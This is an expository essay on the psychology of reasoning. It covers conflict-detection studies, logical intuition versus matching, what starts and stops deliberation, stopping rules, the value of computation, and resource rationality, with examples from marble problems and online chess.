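People who give the wrong answer may have some sense of the right one. Conflict-detection studies test for this by comparing how people handle a conflict problem and a nearly identical control.

In the marble problem, many people wrongly prefer a large tray with nine red marbles out of 100 to a small one with one out of 10. In the control version, the large tray has 11 red marbles, so it is the better choice by either count or proportion (11 per cent against 10 per cent).

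For someone who looks only at the number of red marbles, nine against one and 11 against one are practically the same problem. If people who wrongly choose the large tray in the first version are slower or less confident than people who rightly choose it in the second, the first group must have registered something besides the count. De Neys thinks they intuitively processed the proportion of red marbles, but too weakly for it to decide their answer.

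Wrong answers to conflict problems tend to be slower and less confident than answers to controls, including when people are under time pressure or memory load, though De Neys cites a couple of studies that found no difference. People's lower confidence in the answer of 10 cents fits this pattern. In *Second-guess* (2019), Bago, Raoelison and De Neys let people who had answered 10 cents guess again, and most guessed a smaller amount. They didn't know that the answer was 5 cents, but they seem to have sensed that 10 was too much. Some theorists think this kind of doubt prompts people to deliberate.

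Doubt can have other causes, however. Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, cite evidence that in problems like the one about whether Linda is a feminist bank teller, the options tend to be closer in probability in the conflict versions than in the controls. People could therefore be less confident because the choice is closer. The marble problem avoids this difficulty, since the two trays differ by one percentage point in both versions.

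### Logic or matching?

Someone who answers quickly and correctly may have used a cue that happened to suggest the right answer, rather than following the logic of the problem.

The psychologist Simon Handley and his colleagues produced striking evidence for logical intuition. They told people to ignore logic and judge only whether a conclusion was believable. People still took longer and made more mistakes when believability and validity conflicted. In related studies, people rated the conclusions of valid arguments as more likeable, and even as physically brighter. Nobody had asked them to reason, so they seemed to be doing it involuntarily.

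Handley has since co-written papers that challenge this interpretation. *Logical intuition is not really about logic* (Ghasemi, Handley and colleagues, 2022) asks whether people were responding to validity or to a superficial feature that usually accompanies it. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* (Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens, 2025) explains how to separate the two using four kinds of argument.

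| Premises | Conclusion | Does it follow? | Do the parts match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the tumour disappears, the cancer is cured. The tumour disappears. | The cancer is cured. | Yes | Yes |
| If the tumour disappears, the cancer progresses. The tumour disappears. | The cancer is cured. | No | No |
| If the tumour disappears, the cancer is cured. The cancer is cured. | The tumour disappeared. | No | Yes |
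| If the tumour grows, the cancer is cured. The cancer is cured. | The tumour disappeared. | No | No |

The parts match when the second premise and the conclusion both repeat what the first premise mentions. In the first two arguments, matching and validity go together, so people could prefer the first for either reason. In the last two, neither conclusion follows, so someone sensitive to logic should treat them alike, while someone who relies on matching should find the third more convincing.

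People told to judge believability preferred the third argument to the fourth, as well as the first to the second, as matching predicts. The 2025 design guards against the possibility that odd premises, such as "If the tumour grows, the cancer is cured", explain this result. It also includes unbelievable conclusions, and with those the matching arguments have the odd premises.

Kosourikhina and Handley also report that the tendency to like valid arguments more than invalid ones disappears when experimenters control for surface features such as repeated words. They add that people with less working memory, or who are doing a memory task at the same time, are worse at telling valid from invalid arguments even when they are only rating how much they like them. This suggests that some of the supposedly intuitive effect depends on deliberation.

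Matching would also change what conflict-detection studies measure. The argument that roses are flowers because both need water is invalid but has a believable conclusion, so experimenters class it as a conflict problem. But if people intuitively and wrongly accept the argument as valid, their intuition agrees with their belief, and they should feel no conflict. With humans in place of roses, the argument is still invalid and its conclusion is unbelievable, so experimenters would use this version as a control. Yet anyone who intuitively accepts the argument's form will feel a conflict with what they know about humans.

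For invalid arguments of this sort, people should therefore be slower and less confident on the supposed controls. Kosourikhina and Handley cite a study by Brisson and colleagues in which invalid arguments mostly produced this reversed effect, while valid arguments mostly produced the usual one. People were apparently noticing a clash between two intuitions, and the one that experimenters had called logical was sometimes wrong.

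The tumour experiments show that quick judgements don't reliably track validity, but matching is only one possible explanation. According to Johnson-Laird and Byrne's mental model theory, someone who hears "if the tumour disappears, the cancer is cured" at first pictures only the case in which both happen. It is then natural to infer that if the cancer is cured, the tumour has disappeared. To see the mistake, the person would have to picture a cure in which the tumour remains. On this account, people do reason about the situation but leave out a possibility that matters. A third view is that people judge how probable the conclusion is, and a cured patient's tumour has probably disappeared.

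Matching also doesn't explain all of the result in *Fast logic?*. Bago and De Neys made invalid syllogisms by swapping the second premise and the conclusion of valid ones. For example, "All dogs have four legs; puppies are dogs; therefore puppies have four legs" would become "All dogs have four legs; puppies have four legs; therefore puppies are dogs". The parts match equally well in both, so someone who relied on matching alone would accept both. Yet the success rates of 46 and 77 per cent imply that, in their first answers, people accepted valid arguments about 23 percentage points more often than invalid ones. This difference could come from another surface cue, some quick deliberation while the premises were on the screen, or a real but weak sensitivity to logic.

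### Rules that have become automatic

Defenders of logical intuition can reply that the intuitions they mean are learned, not inborn. Evans and Stanovich count a rule as intuitive once practice has made it automatic, and many adults have had years of practice with simple proportions and "if" statements. This would explain why people with greater cognitive capacity give better first answers, and why a short explanation of one problem can improve people's first answers to similar ones.

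Kosourikhina and Handley doubt that people quickly accept invalid arguments because of a well-practised logical rule. In studies with abstract content, people accepted arguments of the form "if P then Q; Q; therefore P" about 60 to 70 per cent of the time. They accept them less often when the content makes a counterexample easy to think of, as with humans and flowers. People applying an automatic rule of logic would reject the argument whatever its content. This is a good objection to the idea that intuition follows logic in general, but people could have automated the valid form without learning to reject the invalid one.

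Base-rate problems provide better evidence for logical intuition. In *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate the probability that someone belonged to a group, using either the statistics or their beliefs about such people. They scored each estimate from 0 to 100 by how well it fitted the instruction. When the person's description conflicted with the base rate, the average score fell from 83 to 61 and the average time rose from 6.1 to 7.6 seconds. The effect did not differ reliably between the two instructions, so people seem to have taken in the base rates even when told to ignore them. When the group sizes were less extreme, at about 700 and 300, scores still fell from 67 to 57.

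These people took six or seven seconds per answer and had no memory load, so they had time to deliberate. They may also have thought, correctly, that the base rate was relevant to what they should believe. But the objection that they only used a surface cue is weaker here than it is for arguments about tumours, because the rule "favour the larger group", though it ignores the description, is a large part of what probability theory requires.

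Few researchers on either side now dispute that people can, and often do, answer conflict problems correctly within seconds. They still disagree about how common this is in the bat-and-ball problem, and about whether people are responding to a problem's structure or to a cue that usually accompanies it. Both explanations predict the same answer to most of the problems in these experiments, but they predict different answers to arguments like the one about roses, where someone who matches words will quickly and confidently give the wrong answer.

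## What makes people start and stop deliberating?

Someone who gives a wrong answer quickly and confidently has no obvious reason to think again. If only deliberation can show that 10 cents is wrong, a person would have to deliberate to find out that they need to deliberate. This is the switch problem, and De Neys argues that the leading dual-process theories have not solved it.

When a problem is entirely new and no answer comes to mind, people have to deliberate to get one. Other people can also give them a reason to think again. In De Neys's example, someone hears that a new colleague is named Sue and expects a woman, then starts wondering what went wrong when an officemate mentions that the colleague is a man. But nobody interrupts the person who writes "10 cents" and moves on, so something in that person's own thinking would have to prompt them to reconsider.

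### Five answers that De Neys rejects

The traditional answer, which Kahneman, Stanovich and West favoured, is that deliberation monitors intuition and intervenes when the two disagree. In the bat-and-ball problem, a person would notice that the intuitive answer, 10 cents, conflicts with the correct one, 5 cents. But they could notice this only after working out 5 cents, and by then they would already be deliberating.

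One common proposal is that people always deliberate a little, and make a serious effort only when this light check turns up a conflict with their intuition. De Neys objects that this fails whether or not the light check can produce the right answer. If it can, the answer takes little effort and nearly everyone should reach it. If the right answer takes real effort, the light check can't produce it, so the person has nothing to compare their intuition with.

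The dilemma is less decisive than it looks, because people can sometimes discover that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. In the bat-and-ball problem, subtracting 10 cents from a dollar is enough to rule out 10 cents, and it is easier than finding the correct answer of 5 cents. A light check could therefore start deliberation, though this wouldn't explain why so many people who can subtract miss the error. But in the marble problem, people can see that the large tray is worse only by comparing the two proportions, which is the same as solving the problem.

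Evans and the psychologist Olivier Houdé have each proposed a third kind of process, which automatically compares the results of intuition and deliberation and determines whether more thought is needed. De Neys objects that this process would have nothing to compare until the person had already deliberated, so it can't explain what makes deliberation start.

On the parallel view, people start fast and slow thinking at the same time, so they need no switch to begin deliberating. De Neys shares Evans and Stanovich's objections to this view and adds that if the fast process doesn't wait for the slow one, the person will act before any conflict between the two can be detected. A theorist could propose that people stop deliberating when they don't need to, but would then have to explain how people know they don't need to, which is the switch problem again.

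The last possibility is that people never switch by themselves. They deliberate if no answer comes to mind or if someone tells them to, and otherwise they accept their intuition. De Neys grants that this account is coherent and explains why people answer "10 cents", but objects that it ignores the people who get such problems right. The evidence that people correct themselves unprompted is weaker than it might seem, because researchers in two-response experiments ask everyone to answer again. Byrd's think-aloud study is more helpful, since some people who answered correctly showed signs of reflection without being asked to reconsider.

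### Competing intuitions

De Neys traces these failures to exclusivity, the assumption that only deliberation can produce the right answer. Two-response experiments suggest that intuition can produce it too. If so, a person can have two conflicting intuitions and detect the conflict without deliberating, and the conflict can then start deliberation.

In De Neys's model, each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1. The strength rises and fades over time, and its peak depends on how well the person has practised the response. In the marble problem, the number of red marbles prompts one intuition and the proportions prompt another. If their strengths are *I*₁ and *I*₂, the person's uncertainty is

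*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|

The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, regardless of which intuition is stronger. People deliberate while *U* is above a threshold. De Neys doesn't give the threshold a value, but suppose it is 0.8.

| Situation | *I*₁ | *I*₂ | *U* | Does the person deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One intuition is much stronger | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | No |
| The two are close | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Yes, they start |
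| The person has suppressed the second | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | No, they stop |

The first row could explain why people who fall for a lure are often less confident than people answering a control problem. A single intuition with a strength of 0.9 gives an uncertainty of 0.1. A weak rival intuition raises the uncertainty to 0.4, which is enough to cause some doubt but not to start deliberation.

In the model, people change the strength of their intuitions by suppressing one, finding reasons for it or working out a new answer. They stop deliberating once one intuition is sufficiently stronger than the others, even if it is wrong. If the first intuition is the lure, the third row describes someone who has talked themselves out of the right answer.

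Deliberation can also increase uncertainty for a while. Suppose the person in the second row looks for a reason to believe the lure and can't find one. As the lure's strength falls from 0.7 to 0.6, uncertainty rises from 0.9 to 1. The person keeps deliberating until the lure's strength drops below 0.4, then settles on the other answer.

The formula has trouble with extreme cases. Two rival intuitions with strengths of 0.9 give an uncertainty of 1, but so do two with strengths of 0.1, and so does having no intuition at all. De Neys wants a person with no intuition to deliberate, but that person has to find an answer, while someone with two strong intuitions has to choose between them. He also doubts that people would bother to resolve a conflict between two very weak intuitions, and suggests multiplying the result by both strengths:

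*U* = (1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|) × *I*₁ × *I*₂

Two intuitions of 0.9 now give an uncertainty of 0.81 and two of 0.1 give 0.01, as De Neys intended. But having no intuition gives 0, so a person facing an entirely new problem would feel no uncertainty and never start to think. A single hunch also gives 0, however weak it is. The original formula handled both of these cases. De Neys presents the change as one of several untested ideas for developing a model he calls a work in progress.

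A more basic problem is that researchers have no agreed way to measure the strength of an intuition. If they infer from someone's hesitation that two intuitions were close in strength, the model can fit almost any result. The model also has no term for the stakes. The larger bonus in Enke and colleagues' experiment made people think for longer, although the problems and presumably the intuitions were the same. To explain this, the threshold would have to fall as the stakes rise. De Neys allows the threshold to differ between tasks but doesn't say what sets it.

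### Noticing a conflict and resolving it

*What makes us think?* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2015) proposes an earlier, three-stage model in which deliberation also starts with a conflict between intuitions. Suppose someone has to guess the job of a well-organised person from a group of 900 artists and 100 lawyers. In the first stage, they think of "lawyer" because of the description and "artist" because the group has more artists. In the second, they either notice that these answers conflict or don't. If they notice, they deliberate in the third stage, and either find reasons to keep their first answer or set it aside, which Pennycook and colleagues call decoupling.

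Two people can therefore give the same wrong answer, one because they never noticed the conflict and the other because they noticed it but couldn't let go of their first answer. Pennycook's (2016) thesis *What Makes us Think?*, based on the same research, reports evidence that noticing a conflict and decoupling contribute separately to deliberation, and that people sometimes fail to notice the conflict. De Neys's formula has no separate step for noticing, so someone who feels no conflict must have one intuition that is much stronger than the other. His main addition to the three-stage model is an account of how deliberation stops.

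Sequential-sampling models have no switch that starts deliberation. In these models, a person gathers evidence for each option and answers once the evidence for one of them reaches a set level. Answers come quickly when that evidence builds up fast, so the only thing left to explain is when people stop. De Neys accepts that the same mechanism might control both starting and stopping. But he points out that conflict problems differ from most problems about when to stop, because a plausible answer is available before the person has made any effort. The psychologist Rakefet Ackerman (2026) notes in *It's Time to Opt Out* that researchers have mostly applied sequential-sampling models to simple choices, such as judging which way a display of dots is moving. These choices involve much less knowledge and inference than a reasoning problem.

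A surprise, an instruction, a large reward or a conflict between intuitions could each be enough to make someone deliberate. Another possible trigger can arise even when only one answer has come to mind, and people can report it, unlike the strength of an intuition.

### How right the answer feels

Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook (2011) ran two-response experiments in which people rated how right their first answer felt before they reconsidered it. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) call this the feeling of rightness and distinguish it from final confidence, which is how likely people think their final answer is to be correct.

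The weaker people's feeling of rightness about an answer, the longer they spend rethinking it and the more likely they are to change it. *Fluency and Feeling of Rightness* (Wang and Thompson, 2019) reports this pattern for syllogisms, base-rate problems, Wason's card puzzle and problems like the one about marbles. The pattern also fits De Neys's model, in which a single weak intuition produces more uncertainty than a single strong one.

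How right an answer feels seems to depend largely on fluency, which is how easily the answer comes to mind. When Thompson and her colleagues divided each person's first answers into a faster and a slower half, the faster ones had felt more right. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (2013) reports the same pattern for conditional arguments, and also reports that people did more rethinking when an answer felt less right.

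Fluency is a useful guide when the answers that come easily are usually correct, but a tempting wrong answer comes easily too. In a version of the card puzzle that presented one card at a time, people were quicker to choose cards named in the rule, felt surer of these choices and reconsidered them less, even though being named in the rule doesn't make a card relevant. Wang and Thompson cite several studies in which people's confidence in their reasoning had little relation to whether they were right. If 10 cents feels right because it came to mind quickly, people lack the doubt that should prompt them to check it.

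It is less clear that the feeling of being right or wrong itself affects whether people reconsider. How easily an answer comes to mind might affect both the feeling and the decision to think again. To separate the effects of feeling and ease, Wang and Thompson showed people an irrelevant number after they had judged a syllogism, too late to affect how easily the answer had come. People who saw 80 or 90 per cent rated their answers as more likely to be right than people who saw 10 or 20 per cent, but they were no less likely to want another try. When an answer had come slowly, people rated it as less likely to be right and more often wanted to answer again.

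This favours fluency over the feeling as the cause, but the high and low numbers may have changed how people used the rating scale without changing how they felt. People also only said whether they would like another try, and never got one. In a similar memory experiment that Wang and Thompson describe, irrelevant numbers did affect which word pairs people chose to study again.

### Settling for less confidence

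The simplest rule for ending deliberation is that people stop once they are confident enough, say 80 per cent sure. Ackerman points out two awkward consequences of this rule. People would be as confident in slow answers as in quick ones, because they stop at the same level in both cases, and someone who can't reach 80 per cent would never stop.

De Neys's threshold leads to the same difficulty if two intuitions remain equally strong. He suggests that people who get nowhere may lose interest, so that both intuitions weaken and uncertainty (*U*) falls. But under his main formula, uncertainty would rise. If strengths of 0.7 and 0.6 both fall by half, the difference between them shrinks from 0.1 to 0.05, and *U* rises from 0.9 to 0.95. Loss of interest would end deliberation only under the version of the formula that multiplies by the two strengths.

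Ackerman's solution is that people require less confidence in an answer as time passes. In her diminishing criterion model, which she developed further in 2014, a person might reject an answer they are 40 per cent sure of after ten seconds but accept one they are equally unsure of after a minute. People also have a limit on how long they are willing to spend.

In *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving* (Ackerman, 2013), 44 students tried to find a word that goes with each of three others, such as apple for pine, crab and sauce. The students rated their confidence three seconds into each problem and every 15 seconds after that, and half of them were allowed to answer "don't know".

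Students' confidence rose as they worked on a problem, but they were still least confident in the answers that took longest. A theory based only on fluency has trouble explaining the rise, because if slowness by itself made people less sure, their ratings should have fallen as time passed. Students who could answer "don't know" gave an average first rating of 33 per cent on the second-fastest quarter of problems, and kept working. On the slowest quarter, their average final confidence in the answers they submitted was also 33 per cent.

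These averages come from different problems, so they don't prove that anyone's standard fell. At 33 per cent, one student may continue because they have a promising idea, and another may stop because they have run out. But a student with a fixed standard and no ideas left could have answered "don't know". Nineteen of the 22 students with this option used it at least once, after 57 seconds on average, and they still submitted many answers they doubted.

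Ackerman repeated the experiment with 12 misleading problems, including the bat and ball. Students were again less confident in slow answers than in quick ones, but they were more confident overall than before. People seldom admit they don't know when a problem suggests a wrong answer. Only six of the 20 students with a "don't know" option ever used it, though that group got fewer than half of the problems right.

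Ackerman, Torgovitsky and Yom-Tov, in *Using confidence and consensuality to predict time invested in problem solving*, extended the research to people searching the web. The level of confidence at which people stop deliberating doesn't fall over time in every task, though. In the 2026 study, Ackerman found that people answering general-knowledge questions, such as how many keys a standard piano has, were about as confident in their slow answers as in their quick ones.

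### Giving up

People also stop without an answer they find acceptable, and they often do so early. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed 4,091 human attempts at 400 visual puzzles, which people solved by building a pattern on a grid. Among attempts at the same puzzle, successful ones lasted roughly a quarter longer than failed ones. Across all puzzles, successful and failed attempts took about the same time, but that comparison can hide the difference because people take longer on hard puzzles and also fail them more often.

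Part of the reason may be that building a complete solution takes time, since adjusting for the number of changes people made to the grid reduced the difference by about half. The median number of changes was 16 in the quickest quarter of failed attempts and 79 in the slowest, so some people gave up early while others worked hard and still failed. The data don't identify individuals, so they can't establish whether those who gave up would have succeeded by continuing, or whether those who persisted were better at the puzzles.

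Wang made the same comparison for six open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which write out intermediate steps before answering. The models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and each made only one attempt at each puzzle. The contrast also depended on the task. In a third set of problems, about relations between things, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed each group separately.

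Unlike these data, Ackerman's 2026 study of 596 people shows how confident people were when they gave up. In two of its three experiments, people completed analogies such as "chick is to hen as calf is to" (cow). They chose an answer, rated their confidence and then either submitted the answer or gave up. In most conditions, people gained as much for a correct answer as they lost for a wrong one, and they lost nothing by giving up.

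The students in the first experiment gave up on 13 per cent of the analogies. Their average confidence was 73 per cent in the answers they submitted and 30 per cent in those they withheld. The longer they took, the less confident they were in the answers they submitted (a correlation of −0.37), but their confidence in withheld answers showed no clear trend. Ackerman concludes that people have a third stopping rule besides the falling standard and the time limit. They give up if their confidence is below a floor that stays the same however long they have been thinking.

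The floor would explain why people often give up well before they run out of time. But the evidence that it stays constant is weaker than the evidence that it exists. Many people withheld only a few answers, which makes individual trends hard to measure. Across all three experiments, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average trend ran from −0.20 to 0.30, so a modest rise or fall is possible. People also had to choose an answer before they could give up, so the times measure how long they took to reach an answer they then withheld, and don't directly measure when they would abandon a problem. However, a pilot study found that people gave up about equally often when they didn't have to answer first.

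In one condition, giving up was always the best choice. People started with a bonus of 60 pence and lost four pence for every wrong answer they submitted, while correct answers earned nothing. They could have kept the whole bonus by immediately giving up on every question, but only one of the 63 did. On average, people gave up on 23 per cent of the questions, about twice as many as those with the ordinary rewards.

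## When is more thinking worth its cost?

In one of Ackerman's experiments, answers could only lose people money, so effort could not benefit them financially. Usually, though, thinking can lead to a better choice, and it is worth the effort if that is likely enough. The value of computation quantifies this trade-off as the expected improvement in a decision from one more step of thought, minus the value of the time and effort that step takes.

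*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when the statistician I. J. Good suggested using it to control a chess program's search. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a general theory, which they set out in 1991.

### What one more thought is worth

Suppose a person is choosing between option A, worth 10, and option B, with an expected value of 8. One more thought costs 0.5. It has a 20 per cent chance of showing that B is worth 14 and an 80 per cent chance of showing that B is worth 6.5.

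Without the thought, the person chooses A and gets 10. With it, they switch to B if B turns out to be worth 14, which gains them 4, and otherwise stay with A and gain nothing. The expected gain is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. This is more than the cost of 0.5, so they should think. If the chance of finding that B is worth 14 were only 10 per cent, the expected gain would be 0.4, and they should choose A straight away. In general,

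value of computation = expected value of the best option after thinking − value of the best option now − cost

A thought that can't change the choice is therefore worthless, however much the person learns from it. If B could only be worth 7 or 9, finding out which would remove all the uncertainty about B, but the person would choose A either way. Exact pruning relies on the same principle.

Whether a thought can change the choice also depends on what other options are available. In an example from Hay and colleagues, a risky option is equally likely to be worth 1.5 or −1.5, a safer option is equally likely to be worth 1.75 or 0.25, and a third option has a known value. The table shows the expected gain from finding out what one of the uncertain options is worth, without subtracting the effort of finding out.

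| Value of the known option | Gain from examining the risky option | Gain from examining the safer option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

When the known option is worth 0, a person would take the safer option even at its worst, so there is no point in examining it. When the known option is worth 1, the person should examine the safer option first, because they can fall back on the known option if the safer one turns out to be worth 0.25.

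### Thoughts that pay only together

Someone who considers only the benefit of the next thought can stop thinking too soon. Suppose A is again worth 10 and B has an expected value of 8, but B depends on two unknowns, each equally likely to add or subtract 1.5. Checking either one reduces the final payoff by 0.1. One good result raises B's expected value to only 9.5, so a single check can't change the choice. Two good results raise it to 11, which is 1 more than A. This happens a quarter of the time, so the two checks together have an expected gain of 0.25 and reduce the payoff by at most 0.2.

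*Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the improvement a person can expect from performing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the whole sequence. Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule, which looks only one computation ahead, may stop thinking sooner than the best possible policy would, but never later.

The simpler rule can still work well. Russell and Wefald showed in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that the rule doesn't hold in general, but their Othello program used it and soundly beat a program that used alpha-beta search. Both programs scored positions the same way, but Russell and Wefald's examined significantly fewer. Their program looked first at the branches most likely to affect the choice, whereas alpha-beta search skips only those that provably can't affect it.

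Hay and colleagues also prove that the average number of thinking steps should not exceed the value of knowing everything divided by the cost of a step. In the first example, knowing everything is worth 0.8 and a step costs 0.5, so the limit is an average of 1.6 steps.

In a particular case, though, the right number of simulations can be much larger. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, another succeeds either a third or two-thirds of the time, and a person learns about the second by simulating repeated attempts. After one success and one failure, they know no more than when they began. They can't recover the effort already spent, so if thinking was worthwhile at the start, it still is.

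This seems to conflict with Ackerman's finding that people accept answers they are less confident in as time passes. But in the example, the person knows from the start how informative each simulation will be. Someone who has spent a minute on a word puzzle without an idea has learned that the puzzle is hard for them and that another minute is less likely to help, so accepting a doubtful answer may be sensible.

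### Making the best of a limited mind

Resource rationality is the view that a mind reasons well if it makes the best use of its limited time and processing capacity. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out the approach in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). Oh and Gobet explain in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) that researchers using it judge people by how well their way of thinking balances the quality of their decisions against the time and effort spent deliberating. To apply the approach, researchers have to specify which mental operations people can perform and how much time and effort each one takes.

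Simon's homeowner settles for an acceptable price instead of searching for the best possible one. A resource-rational theorist still optimizes, but looks for the best way of deciding rather than the best price. If waiting is expensive, the best way could be to take the first acceptable offer.

Behaviour that looks hasty can be efficient. In *One and Done?* (2014), Edward Vul, Noah Goodman and colleagues showed that deciding from very few mental samples can be optimal. A mental sample is one imagined outcome, and each possible outcome comes to mind about as often as the person thinks it would happen. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella might picture the afternoon once, see rain and take the umbrella.

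A simple case shows why a few samples can be enough. Suppose a person has to predict which of two things will happen, and the probability of the first is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. They imagine the outcome one or more times and predict the one they imagined most often. Each of these samples takes one second, and acting on the decision takes ten.

| Samples | Correct predictions | Correct predictions per minute |
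|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50.0% | 3.0 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 2.9 |

Even a person who knew the exact probability would be right only 75 per cent of the time, because the less likely outcome sometimes happens. A single sample therefore provides two-thirds of the maximum improvement over guessing that thinking could provide. If acting took 100 seconds instead of ten, five samples would be best, though only slightly better than three.

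These figures are based on the assumption that the person faces many similar decisions and that a mistake means only a missed reward. If one outcome is rare but disastrous, a few samples will usually not include it. For example, someone who imagines three outcomes has an 86 per cent chance of missing a disaster that has a 5 per cent probability. The calculation also shows only that deciding from so few samples could be reasonable, not that people actually do it.

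### Learned values or looking ahead

People can also save thought through model-free choice, which relies on what has worked before. Crockett (2013) points out in *Models of morality* that this can mislead people when an action that has usually turned out well now has a bad outcome. In model-based choice, people avoid this problem by working out what the action will lead to, but this takes more effort.

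Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011) to find out which kind of choice people use. A person first chooses between two pictures. Each usually leads to its own second pair of pictures, but occasionally leads to the other picture's pair. The person then chooses from the new pair and may win money. The chances of winning change slowly, so people have to keep learning.

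Rare transitions best distinguish model-free from model-based choice. Suppose the left picture usually leads to the blue pair and the right picture to the green pair. A person chooses the left picture, unexpectedly gets the green pair and wins. A model-free chooser will tend to pick the left picture again because that choice was rewarded. A model-based chooser will tend to switch to the right picture because it leads to the green pair more often. Daw and colleagues found that people's choices mixed the two patterns.

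Kuperwajs and colleagues describe two challenges to this reading. Some researchers argue that more sophisticated model-free learning could produce the pattern that looks like planning. Others argue that people who seem model-free may be planning with a mistaken idea of how the task works. People can also plan when they receive a reward or rest between choices, so a quick choice may draw on earlier deliberation.

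If people have both methods, something must determine which one they use. Daw and colleagues proposed in 2005 that people use whichever method gives the less uncertain estimate. In other theories, people weigh the accuracy they would gain by looking ahead against the time it takes, an idea closer to the value of computation. People may also combine the methods by looking a few steps ahead and using learned values for the steps after that.

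Raising the stakes helps distinguish these accounts. Making a reward five times as large makes a better choice worth five times as much, but it doesn't make either method more certain. In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017), Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman found that people planned more when the stakes were higher, provided that planning earned more than relying on learned values. When the two methods earned about the same, higher stakes made no difference. This is hard to explain if people consider only uncertainty, or if they simply try harder whenever more money is available.

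People seem to treat effort itself as something to avoid. In *Decision making and the avoidance of cognitive demand* (2010), Kool and colleagues reported six experiments in which people could choose between more and less demanding work. In one, they drew cards from either of two decks and made simple judgements about the numbers on them. One deck made them switch more often between two kinds of judgement, and people tended to avoid it. A wish to save time or avoid errors did not fully explain this preference, and some people had it without noticing how the decks differed.

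### Thinking time in chess

Experiments like these use simple tasks. Online chess allows a test with much larger decision trees, because the website Lichess records how long each move takes. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12.5 million Lichess games in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, leaving out the opening moves, which players often plan in advance.

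To estimate how useful it was to think about a position, they used Stockfish, a chess program that plays better than any human. They compared the move it chose after a very shallow search with the move it chose after a deep one. They measured the benefit of thinking as the difference in the player's estimated chance of winning between the two moves.

In one position, the shallow search favoured taking a pawn with the queen. The deep search showed that the opponent could then sacrifice a rook and force checkmate, and that offering to exchange queens would prevent this. The extra thinking was very valuable there, but it had no benefit when both searches chose the same move.

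Players thought longer when thinking had a greater benefit, under all 11 time limits in the data. In games with ten minutes per player, they spent about 6.7 seconds longer on a move when thinking could improve their chance of winning by 40 percentage points than when it could not help. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. The relationship was somewhat stronger among better players. But it was weak for individual moves, with a correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 within a player's game.

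Players can't know how useful thinking will be until they have done it, so Russek and colleagues also estimated the benefit a player could expect beforehand, treating the values of five promising moves as uncertain. This expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Even when the deep search confirmed the first choice, players had thought longer if another move might easily have turned out better. They were not necessarily wasting time, just as the person choosing between A and B is right to think despite an 80 per cent chance of still choosing A.

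For this estimate, Russek and colleagues set the uncertainty about each move by how much its score changed between the shallow and deep searches. They assumed that players could sense this uncertainty before calculating, but players might not be able to.

In chess, longer thinking doesn't usually go with better moves. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, studied more than 215,000 moves by professional players. In the slowest games, players were about two percentage points less likely to find the best move for each extra minute they spent on it, even after adjusting for how hard the position was for a computer. This is probably because players spend longer on positions they find difficult, so the result doesn't show that the extra time made their moves worse.

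Comparing the same players with more and less time is a better way to see what time contributes. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) did this for 20 grandmasters who had played in both a slow and a fast tournament. Their errors lost them an average of 0.20 pawns per move when they had about three minutes per move, and 0.38 pawns when they had 7.5 seconds. Having 24 times as long only about halved the loss, so the first few seconds of thought must have contributed most of the quality of their moves.

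### Can a high enough cost excuse anything?

Resource rationality would explain very little if researchers could choose the cost of thinking after seeing what people did. In the first example, a person who chooses A without thinking is rational if a thought costs them more than 0.8, and a person who thinks is rational if it costs less. By the same reasoning, everyone who answers "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem would count as rational, since checking might have been too much trouble.

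In the visual puzzles that Wang analysed, people's successful attempts lasted longer than their failed ones, by about 38 per cent on the hardest puzzles and 14 per cent on the easiest. Wang suggests that people keep going when they expect further work to help and care enough about the result. That may be true, but the data don't include what people expected or how much they cared.

One solution is to test predictions that hold whatever the cost of thinking. Kool, Gershman and Cushman did this by raising the stakes, since a fixed cost of planning matters less when a better choice earns more. Ackerman also tested a condition in which answers could only lose money. Any cost of thinking, however small, should have made people give up at once, but almost no one did. A defender of the theory could explain this by saying that people enjoyed the questions, but only by choosing the cost after seeing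 the results.

Researchers can also set the value of thinking time in advance. In tasks where people earn rewards over time, researchers often value each second at the average amount a person earns per second, because a person gives that up by pausing. For example, someone who earns six points a minute should spend another ten seconds on a decision only if they expect the extra thought to gain them more than one point.

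This method doesn't suit chess, where players want to win before their time runs out. Russek and colleagues instead compared how often players won from equally good positions with different amounts of time left. Using up time reduced a player's chance of winning, especially when little time remained. From this they calculated the longest a player should think for a given benefit, without using data on how long players actually thought.

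As the benefit of thinking rose, both the calculated times and the players' real times increased, but less and less steeply. The two agree only in the shape of the curve, because the researchers had to choose a scaling factor for how quickly people calculate. Players also adjusted less to the time remaining than they should have according to the calculation.

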